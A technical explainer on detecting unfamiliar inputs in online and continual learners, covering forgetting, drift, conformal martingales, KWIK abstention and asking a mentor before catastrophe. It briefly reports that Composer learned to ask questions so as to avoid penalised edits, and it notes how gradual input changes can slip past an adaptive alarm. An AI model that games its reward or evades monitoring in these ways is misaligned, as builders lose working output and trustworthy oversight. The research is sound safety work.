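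Even when no data is discarded, a model can receive an input without learning from it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a 2025 post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a smaller Cursor model that suggests the next edit as a person types. In the post's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets -0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. Each request contributes to the training update its reward times the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely, so a request where the model shows nothing contributes nothing. The model receives over 400 million requests a day, so a record of everything it has seen would contain a great many inputs that contributed nothing to its training.

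### Inputs that depend on what the learner does

A learner can also change its own future data. After training with this reward, the suggestion model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, which left it fewer acceptances and rejections to learn from. Composer at one point learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. Its developers found that the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if they had not changed the reward. Users respond differently to a question than to an edit, so this habit would also have changed the requests the model received.

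The warehouse robot can get stuck avoiding the ramp. Suppose it takes the long way round whenever h is high. It then never measures the ramp again, so h keeps rising as the old measurements count for less, and the ramp becomes more unfamiliar. A robot that used the ramp every day in the same building would have it in its recent data, so the ramp's absence reflects the first robot's choice of route and is no evidence that anything in the warehouse has changed.

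The odds calculation for absent inputs uses the missing mass M, which is defined only relative to one source. If the source drifts or responds to the learner, no single value of M applies to the whole history, which undermines the calculation. Littlestone gives an extreme case, in which an adversary repeats one input many times and then moves on to others that the learner can't yet answer. After 1,000 copies of the same input, no input has occurred exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of M is zero, even though every later input may be new.

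Gradual drift is more common and harder to notice. If each week's inputs closely resemble the previous week's, the inputs may not leave the training distribution in any particular week, even if hardly any of them resemble the initial data after two years. Whether today's inputs are out-of-distribution then depends on which past period one compares them with.

### How quickly neural networks forget

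In the linear example, trips along the flat did not change the ramp estimate. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its inputs, so training on some of them can make its answers to others worse. This happens even when the network keeps revisiting its training data. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) counts how often a network forgets a training example, meaning that it misclassifies one it had earlier classified correctly. Over five training runs, 91.7% of the handwritten digits in MNIST were never forgotten, compared with only 31.3% of the images in CIFAR-10. An online learner may see each input only once, with no later chance to relearn it.

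In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) defined a model as having forgotten an example k steps after last training on it if a given membership inference method succeeds no more often than a chosen rate, such as the 50% expected from guessing. They planted examples that a network could learn only by memorising, continued training without them, and repeatedly tested whether their traces were still detectable.

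Researchers planted images in the training data of an ImageNet classifier, inserting them ten times in one training step. The precision of the membership test (the share of its "member" verdicts that were right) then took another ten passes through ImageNet to fall to about 65%. For a speech recogniser, they planted random phrases and measured how highly the model ranked each one among all the phrases they might have planted. When they stopped training on the phrases, a typical one ranked in about the top 1/16,000. After 10,000 more steps it ranked in about the top 1/50, and after another 40,000 in the top quarter, little better than a phrase that was never in the training data. A language model with 110 million parameters forgot its planted sequences within 10,000 steps, even those repeated up to 100 times.

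How fast an example faded depended mostly on how often the model had seen it and how hard it was. On ImageNet, images inserted once were less detectable after 200 steps than images inserted ten times were after roughly 20,000. Unusual examples lasted longer than typical ones. For a learner that estimates an average from randomly drawn data, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues prove a limit on how well anyone could tell which of two opposite examples, v or −v, it started from. The limit is proportional to

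vᵀΣ⁻¹v / k,

where Σ is the covariance of the data and k is the number of later steps. The numerator has the same form as h. An example far outside the usual spread can therefore leave a longer-lasting trace, but the limit still halves each time k doubles.

These models are small by today's standards, and a failed test does not prove that a trace is gone, since a better method might find it. In one experiment, a trace clearly remained even after 95 further passes through the data. A tester who knew the complete training data and their exact order could rerun the training with and without a planted example and compare the results, which identified members with 97% accuracy. The builder of an online learner might have a log of the data and their order, but anyone with that log can look the input up instead of running the test.

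A network can lose the ability to classify a training example correctly while keeping a detectable trace of it. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, reports that networks are prone to start misclassifying atypical and mislabelled training examples again, yet these examples remain easier to identify as members than typical ones, for which membership inference stays at around 50%. So the network may correctly classify a Siamese even though its photograph left no detectable trace, and misclassify a Sphynx whose photograph left a clear one. An alarm that treated a detectable trace as a sign of familiarity would get both cases wrong.

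### What changes from one update to the next

A tester who has kept earlier versions of a model can identify training inputs much more accurately than one who has only the latest. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues updated a CIFAR-10 classifier on 250 new images and tried to distinguish those images from others from the same source. A threshold on the updated model's loss was right 53% of the time, compared with up to 68% for the ratio of the losses before and after the update.

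They then made several updates in a row, each on a new batch, and asked the tester whether an image had been in any of the batches and, if so, which one. With two updates, the best method was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With eight, it was right 38.1% of the time, compared with 6.25%. So the versions of a model contain information about when it was trained on an input, but after eight updates the best method still got the full answer wrong more often than not.

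The result also depended on how new the images were. The classifier had to tell animals from vehicles. When the update replaced aeroplanes and cats with cars and birds, the membership test's accuracy rose from 56% for the mildest shift to 69% for the strongest. When the update replaced cars and cats with trucks and dogs, which look more like the images they replaced, accuracy fell from 69% to 56%. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues explain that a drastic shift forces the model to fit the particular images in the update. The linear learner behaves similarly, since it corrects a larger fraction of its error when h is high.

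In *continual learning*, a model learns a series of tasks one after another. Chen, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) note in *Adaptive Retention & Correction* that data from previous tasks can count as out-of-distribution for a model that has just trained on its current task. They find such inputs with a method inspired by OOD detection. If the model assigns an input to one of the newest classes but is barely more confident in that class than in the most likely older class, the method treats the input as probably belonging to an earlier task. The method is meant to flag kinds of input that the model did train on, so reading a flag as "not in the training data" would reverse its meaning.

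Chen and colleagues also found that the answer depends on which part of the network one examines. They trained image models on ten tasks of 20 classes each. By the end, the models often assigned images from the first task to recent classes. They then froze everything but the last layer and retrained that layer on an earlier task, which brought accuracy close to that of a model trained on all the tasks at once. The features that separate the old classes had survived, and the damage was mostly in the last layer, which turns features into labels. A detector that measures distances between features might therefore classify an old input as familiar even when the model can no longer label it correctly.

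### The reply that a learner is frozen between updates

One reply is that an online learner's parameters don't change between updates. At any moment it is a frozen model with a definite history, so one can always ask whether an input was in the data that produced the current version.

The reply is correct and settles when to run the test. The test should compare an input with the data used up to the last update, and it should run before the next one. The reply also helps builders whose systems update in large batches. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of its suggestion model and collect the data for the next. At 400 million requests a day, that is roughly 25 to 33 million requests per version, which is plenty for setting a threshold on some of them and using it on the rest.

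A record of everything an online learner has trained on doesn't show how much each part still affects the current version. Yesterday's data may affect it a great deal and last year's hardly at all. A model that is pretrained and then fine-tuned has the same problem, but its developers can measure once how well it still handles the early data, and the result holds for as long as they use that model. For an online learner, the result may be out of date after the next update.

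The record of inputs seen so far also only grows, so an input that has entered it never leaves. Over the years, the test raises fewer and fewer alarms on inputs that recur, even if the learner has forgotten what it learned from them. The heavy ramp trip would pass the test after 500 flat trips, and also after 50,000.

Freezing the learner does not stop the source of its inputs from changing, either. A false alarm rate measured on one morning's requests describes only that morning's version and users. The next version gives different scores. The guarantee for a conformal threshold also requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, and inputs from before and after a change in their source are not.

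The reply helps least with the kind of learner that Littlestone describes, which may change after every input. Each version may judge only one input before it is replaced, and nobody can measure a false alarm rate from a single input.

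## What can be tested instead in an online learner

A builder can still run informative tests on an online learner, but must first choose what to compare its inputs with. The reference can be a fixed copy of old data, a summary that changes with the learner, the recent inputs, or the set of rules still consistent with the data.

### A dated snapshot

The simplest choice is to save a snapshot of the training data on a fixed date, such as 1 September, and test whether an input appears in it. Later updates can't change the answer, so the lookup, the missing-mass estimate and the calibrated threshold work as they do for a frozen model.

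Their guarantees hold only while ordinary inputs come from the source that produced the snapshot. If that source changes, the test keeps flagging inputs that have become routine, like the robot's heavy ramp trips. The snapshot also doesn't show what the learner has since forgotten. The builder can check for forgetting by keeping a set of old inputs with known answers and running the learner on them after each update. If its error on the heavy ramp trip has grown, an input that matches that record should no longer count as familiar. This check covers only the kinds of input in the set.

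A builder can also choose when the model changes. The system collects data in use, but the builder trains each new version separately and reviews it before release, so the model is frozen between releases. At each release, the builder moves the snapshot forward and recalibrates the alarm. This delays learning, so an obstacle that appears on Monday may keep causing alarms until the next release.

Safety regulators have favored this arrangement. The March 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers models frozen at approval and excludes systems that learn in operation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows more change in medical devices. Its December 2024 guidance describes a *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks.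 If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can include automatic updates, but the manufacturer must set their limits in advance.

### When the unknown classes become known

In research on continual learning, the reference for what counts as in-distribution usually changes as the model learns. Suppose the cat company adds 40 breeds to its classifier each year. A detector has to flag a photograph of a breed due next year as out-of-distribution now and accept it after the update, while still accepting the breeds added in earlier years.

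Udayangani, Salim and colleagues test this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026). They divide a collection of images into tasks, each with its own classes, and train a model on one task after another. Before each new task, they treat test images from all the earlier tasks as familiar and those from the next task as OOD. The model isn't allowed to store old images, so a detector can't search them or measure distances to them.

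They found that detectors had the most trouble telling OOD images from the oldest classes. Their method tries to correct this in two ways. It uses a pretrained image model whose parameters stay fixed, and trains a classifier on that model's features. The classifier describes each feature by its closeness to a row of evenly spaced points. A width setting determines how quickly the response falls off with distance, so narrow responses separate similar images more sharply. The width for task t is a multiple of the spacing between points,

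α_t = α_min + (t − 1)/(N − 1) × (α_max − α_min),

where N is the total number of tasks. With five tasks, an α_min of 0.5 and an α_max of 1, the widths run from 0.5 for the oldest task to 1 for the newest.

The other correction compares the input with *keys* instead of a stored training set. Keys are short lists of numbers that the model learns for each task so that they resemble the features of that task's images. The score is the classifier's confidence multiplied by (1 + s)/2, where s is the input's cosine similarity to the nearest key (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones). An image with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.81 if s is 0.8, but only 0.54 if s is 0.2.

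The table gives results on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

| Tasks | AUC, ordinary classifier | AUC, new method | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 73.9% | 80.9% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 68.4% | 77.5% |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 61.7% | 75.7% |

The gain was much smaller on ImageNet-R, which contains sketches, cartoons and other renditions of objects. With five tasks, the AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.859. Udayangani and colleagues explain that narrow responses help the model tell similar bird species apart but can also make it reject unusual images of a class it knows. Another drawback is that the formula for the widths requires the total number of tasks, which nobody knows in advance for a system in use.

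### How learning in stages affects detection

Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*. They combined 15 continual learning methods with 14 detectors, then added versions that also prepare the model for OOD inputs during training, for a total of over 450 combinations. They split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 or 20 tasks and, as in the bird experiment, counted classes from later tasks as OOD.

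Their results let us compare six continual learners with a model retrained at each stage on all the data so far. The detector is always a threshold on the model's confidence.

| Tasks | AUC when retrained on all data | AUC of the six continual learners |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.64 |

Retraining on all the data gave the same AUC regardless of the number of stages. The continual learners did worse as the number of stages grew, and the weakest ended up close to chance. Even the retrained model's AUC was modest, so forgetting doesn't explain all the missed detections.

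The learner that classified best was not always the easiest to monitor. With ten tasks, DynamicER, which adds new parts to the network for new tasks, had an average accuracy of 60% but an AUC of 0.58. LwF, which penalizes changes to the model's earlier outputs, had an accuracy of 46% and an AUC of 0.61.

Simple scores based on the model's outputs were generally the most reliable. The Mahalanobis distance did badly with most learners, probably because the benchmark computes a class's average features only once, when the model learns that class. Further training changes the network, so the features of new photographs from an old class are no longer close to the stored average. The exception was iCaRL, which classifies images by comparing them with a template for each class. With iCaRL, the Mahalanobis distance did 12% better than it did on the retrained model.

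Gupta and colleagues also trained some models to be unsure about 300,000 unrelated images. With ten tasks, this raised the AUC from 0.65 to 0.72 for a learner that simply replays stored examples, with almost no loss of accuracy. For iCaRL, it lowered the AUC and cut accuracy from 58% to 25%. A builder therefore has to test the detector and the learning method together.

### How slow drift gets past a moving reference

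Tasks with separate classes have clear boundaries, but some changes are gradual, such as a camera lens clouding over. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied gradual change in *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection*. They assume that the distributions of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs each move by less than a small distance ε per time step, so each can move by almost Nε over N steps.

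The method trains the network to adapt using only a few new examples. Once in use, it receives 100 unlabelled images at each step and adjusts the last parts of the network so that the outputs on these images resemble those on the original training images. It also generates artificial outliers near the edges of the known classes and trains the network to reject them.

A detector can be good at telling digits from foreign images even when the classifier gets most of the digits wrong. In one test, the labelled training images were upright handwritten digits. The model was then trained on digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, and adapted to rotations from 120 to 174 degrees in steps of 6. The average AUC for telling digits from foreign images was 0.977, but the model identified only 35.6% of the digits correctly. Some errors are unavoidable, because a six turned upside down looks like a nine. Without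 adaptation, the best detector had almost the same AUC, 0.975, and only 25.6% of the digits were identified correctly.

Adaptation helped detection more on photographs with fog, blur and similar corruptions. For CIFAR-10 classes, the average AUC was 0.71 with adaptation, compared with 0.61 for the best detector without it, and accuracy reached 64%.

In these experiments, all 100 images at each step come from the familiar classes, so the model never adapts to a foreign image by mistake. This is hard to ensure in deployment, where new inputs aren't labeled as familiar or foreign. If a system adapts to whatever its detector accepts, slow drift can lead it to accept almost anything.

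Suppose the warehouse robot monitors the vibration of a motor. It flags a reading more than 3 units above a reference value m, which starts at 0. After accepting a reading x, it moves the reference a tenth of the way towards it:

m ← m + 0.1(x − m).

A bearing now starts to fail, and each reading is 0.2 units higher than the last. If g is the gap between a reading and the reference, the next gap is 0.9g + 0.2. The gap therefore rises towards 2 and never reaches 3, so there is still no alarm after 1,000 readings, when the vibration has risen by 200 units. A fixed reference of 0 would have triggered an alarm at the 16th reading.

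If the readings drift by v at each step and the reference moves a fraction η of the way towards each one, the gap between them settles at v/η. The alarm goes off only if this gap exceeds its threshold. Slower updating makes the test more sensitive to drift, but also slower to accept harmless changes. If the gap stays below the threshold, excluding flagged inputs from the updates doesn't help, because no readings are flagged. An attacker who can send many inputs could exploit this by changing them gradually.

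The builder can instead keep a moving reference and a fixed one. If an input is close to the moving reference but far from the fixed one, the source has drifted, and a person can check whether the drift is harmless before anyone updates the fixed reference.

### Testing the stream for change

The order of the vibration readings is evidence that their source is changing, because each reading is the highest so far. An unchanging source would be very unlikely to produce a long run of record highs.

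A *sequential test* checks for such evidence after every input and can stop at any time. It can use the conformal p-value described earlier. Here, the test ranks each new input's score among all the scores in the stream so far and breaks ties at random. If the inputs are exchangeable, the resulting p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. This requires a fixed scoring rule, so the scores should come from a frozen detector, though the learner can keep updating. Otherwise, an update to the learner could change the scores while the inputs stayed the same.

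Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2003), in *Testing Exchangeability On-Line*, turned these p-values into a betting game now known as a *conformal test martingale*. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. After each input, the test multiplies the capital by f(p), where f is a function that averages 1 over the range from 0 to 1. One possible choice is

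f(p) = 1/(2√p).

A p-value of 0.01 then multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Suppose the first p-values after the game starts are 0.04, 0.01, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.04. Starting from 1, the capital becomes 2.5, 12.5, 12.5, 62.5 and about 156.

If nothing has changed, the game is fair and the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches C is then at most 1/C. An alarm that goes off when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the system runs. An alarm that flags single inputs has no such limit and keeps going off falsely at its chosen rate. In the failing bearing example, each p-value is at most 1 divided by the number of readings so far, so the capital passes 100 by the 17th reading.

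The strict guarantee makes the test slow to detect a change after a long run of ordinary inputs. With this f, the logarithm of the capital falls by an average of 0.19 for each ordinary input, so after 1,000 of them the capital is typically around 10⁻⁸⁴. Even if every later input had a p-value of 0.01, the capital would take about 120 more inputs to reach 100.

A common remedy is to give the gambler one new unit of capital before each input:

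R_t = (1 + R_(t−1)) f(p_t).

R can't fall below 0.5 after the first input, so an old quiet period no longer delays the alarm. If the builder sets the alarm at C, the average time to a false alarm is at least C inputs. With C at 100,000, seven p-values of 0.01 in a row trigger the alarm, even if R starts at 0.5. But the builder gives up the lifetime guarantee, so a system that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm.

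Like the batch tests described earlier, neither version is good at finding a single unfamiliar input. One lion after 1,000 cats would typically multiply the capital by about 22, too little to reach 100 from a starting capital of 1. The test can also miss a change that is too slow to stand out from normal variation, or one that doesn't affect the score. New inputs also join the pool used for ranking. If the source changes after 1,000 inputs, about half the pool is of the new kind after another 1,000, and p-values for further inputs of that kind can be anything up to about 0.5. The evidence is strongest soon after the change, so the builder should act on an alarm promptly and start a new pool once someone has investigated.

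This kind of alarm is most useful as a signal to recalibrate. It shows that the guarantees for the single-input alarm may no longer hold, but not whether the learner's answers have become worse.

### Whether the data already settle the answer

None of these tests checks directly whether plausible rules that fit the data disagree about an input. The "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) framework, mentioned earlier, does. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define it as a game:

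1. An adversary chooses the true rule from a set H that the learner also has.
2. The adversary chooses an input, in any way it likes.
3. The learner gives an answer or returns "don't know".
4. If it gives an answer, the answer must be within a small error ε of the truth. One worse answer loses the whole game.
5. If it returns "don't know", it receives the correct answer, possibly with some random noise.
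6. The game continues with the next input.

The learner must keep its probability of losing below a chosen limit δ and its number of "don't know" responses below a bound fixed in advance. Without that bound, a learner could win every time by always answering "don't know".

When H is finite and the correct answers have no noise, a simple method works. The learner keeps a list of all the rules that fit the answers so far. If the rules agree about a new input, the learner gives their common answer. If they disagree, it abstains and then deletes every rule that was wrong.

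*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) analyzes a case with four rules that can be applied to the warehouse robot. Suppose the robot knows that the most crates it can safely carry up the ramp is one, two, three or four, but it doesn't know which. The true limit is three.

| Crates | Limits still possible | What they imply | Robot's response | Correct answer received |
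|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Limit 1: unsafe. Others: safe | Don't know | Safe |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | Limit 2: unsafe. Others: safe | Don't know | Safe |
| 1 | 3, 4 | Both: safe | Safe | None |
| 4 | 3, 4 | Limit 3: unsafe. Limit 4: safe | Don't know | Unsafe |
| 5 | 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | None |

The robot abstains three times, which is the maximum. Each disagreement means that at least one rule is wrong, and the correct answer eliminates it, while the true rule always survives. In general, a learner with |H| rules therefore abstains at most |H| − 1 times. With a luckier order, it abstains fewer times. If the first load had been three crates, the answer "safe" would have eliminated two limits at once, and one more question would have identified the true limit.

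A lookup would have flagged all five loads, since none had occurred before. The KWIK learner answered correctly for one crate and five crates without having seen either. The KWIK guarantee requires no training distribution and holds even if the learner's own behaviour affects which inputs come next.

Li, Littman and Walsh also describe a KWIK learner that is in effect a lookup. It memorises every correct answer it receives and abstains on any input without one, so it may abstain once for every possible input. In their example, one regular at a bar starts fights and another prevents them, and the learner must predict from the group present whether there will be a fight. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to assign the two roles. The memorising learner could abstain 1,024 times, while a learner that eliminates role assignments inconsistent with the answers abstains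 at most 89 times.

Sets with infinitely many rules can work too. Suppose the robot's energy use is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, as in the earlier example but with no random variation. One trip with a crate on the flat and one with a crate on the ramp determine both weights. The robot can then predict any combination, including three crates up the ramp. With d unknown weights, it needs to abstain at most d times.

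Noise makes this much harder. To estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads, a KWIK learner has to abstain about

ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

times. To be within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence, it needs 185 tosses, and to be within 0.05 it needs 738. There is only one possible input in this problem, the same coin each time. A lookup would call it familiar after one toss, when the learner still had almost no idea of the right answer. For linear rules with noise, the best bound that the 2008 paper gives grows roughly as d³/ε⁴.

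### Where the guarantee breaks down

The true rule has to be in H. Suppose the limit is three crates on a dry ramp but one on a wet ramp. None of the robot's four rules distinguishes wet ramps from dry ones. After the questions in the table, only the limit of three remains, so the robot will confidently carry three crates up the ramp even when it is wet.

The learner also cannot discover the mistake. Balsubramani (2015) points out in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that a KWIK learner receives correct answers only when it abstains. A learner with one rule left never abstains. A builder could also have a person check a random sample of the learner's confident answers. If the person's answer contradicts the last remaining rule, the set H was wrong.

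Zhang and Chaudhuri show that this problem has no general solution. Suppose the truth differs from some rule in H on at most l inputs. Then for some finite H, any learner that abstains only a finite number of times makes at least l mistakes in the worst case. A larger H is more likely to contain the truth, but it also has more rules that can disagree, so the learner abstains more often.

Some easy problems also require many abstentions. Suppose exactly one of the 2²⁰ possible 20-digit binary codes opens a door, and the learner has to predict whether each code will work. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can answer "no" until it is wrong once, and then it knows the code. A KWIK learner isn't allowed that mistake, so it may have to abstain on 1,048,575 codes.

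*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives both limits as reasons why KWIK is not enough. The real world is too complicated for the true rule to be in a system's set of hypotheses, and KWIK works only for very simple sets, such as small finite ones or linear rules with few variables. Nobody can list every rule that a large neural network could represent. A builder might train several networks and have the system abstain when they disagree, but this loses KWIK's guarantee, because the networks may all make the same mistake.

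### Trading mistakes for fewer questions

Allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider a learner that receives the correct answer after every input and may make up to k mistakes. The learner follows the majority of the rules consistent with the answers so far if the minority is small, and otherwise abstains.

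With a million rules and one permitted mistake, the dividing line is 1,000. Each abstention then eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so there can be at most 1,000 abstentions before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 rules, because only the minority survives. From then on the learner plays by the strict KWIK rules, which adds fewer than 1,000 further abstentions. The general bound is

(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

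| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions needed at most, for a million rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

The last row is Littlestone's majority vote, which never needs to abstain. (The bound for zero mistakes is the exact |H| − 1.) Whether fewer questions are worth more mistakes depends on how harmful the mistakes are. It is acceptable for a cat classifier to get two breeds wrong if that avoids almost a million questions, but even one collision may be too many for a robot near people.

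Among learners that don't use randomness, Zhang and Chaudhuri's method makes the fewest mistakes and abstentions in the worst case for any given set of rules H. It also applies to some infinite sets. But like Sayedi and colleagues' method, it can require far too much computation when H is large.

Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, drop the requirement that any rule be right. A mistake costs at most 1 and an abstention costs c, which is typically less than 1. The learner chooses among K "experts", each of which has one rule for answering and another for when to abstain. The *regret* is the learner's expected total cost minus that of the best single expert. For T inputs, even if an adversary chooses them, it is at most

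√(2(c² + 1)T ln K).

With 100 experts, 100,000 inputs and a c of 0.1, the regret is at most about 965, or roughly 0.01 per input. But the bound only compares the learner with its experts, so if every expert confidently mislabels lions, the learner can do the same without any regret.

In this setting the learner doesn't receive the correct answer when it abstains, which is the reverse of KWIK. An assistant that only replies "I don't understand" learns nothing about the right reply. If abstaining means asking a person who then supplies the answer, KWIK is the better model. A builder needs to know which kind of feedback the system gets before relying on either guarantee.

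### Asking for help before a catastrophe

Bounds on total loss assume that the system can recover from its mistakes, but some mistakes end the process. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore score an agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe over its whole run. This is the product of the chances that each action is safe. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

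The agent can ask a mentor what to do, and its regret measures how much worse its chances of avoiding catastrophe are than the mentor's. It learns nothing from acting alone, because it would find out that an action was catastrophic too late. The analysis assumes that knowledge carries over between similar inputs. If the mentor's action is safe in one situation, taking the same action in another increases the danger by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two.

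Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, under these assumptions alone, an agent must in general either keep asking for help on a fixed share of its inputs or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a set that is learnable in the ordinary online setting, where mistakes are recoverable. In that case, their algorithm's regret and the share of inputs on which it asks for help both approach zero as the number of inputs grows.

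The algorithm combines a standard online learner with a distance check. The learner proposes an action, and the agent takes it if the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise the agent asks the mentor. It also asks occasionally at random, so that the learner keeps getting information. The distance check resembles a nearest-neighbour lookup, but it searches only situations the mentor has answered, and the answer must match the proposed action. A robot that has often seen the mentor push boxes aside would still ask before pushing a person, provided its distance measure places the person far from the boxes.

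That condition is the hardest to guarantee in practice. With the coarse readings described earlier, the measured distance between a person and a box is zero, so the robot won't ask the mentor for help. The bounds also get weaker as the number of input dimensions grows, because situations can differ in more ways and the agent needs more examples to have one nearby. The bounds only compare the agent with the mentor, so an agent can match a careless mentor perfectly and still cause a catastrophe.
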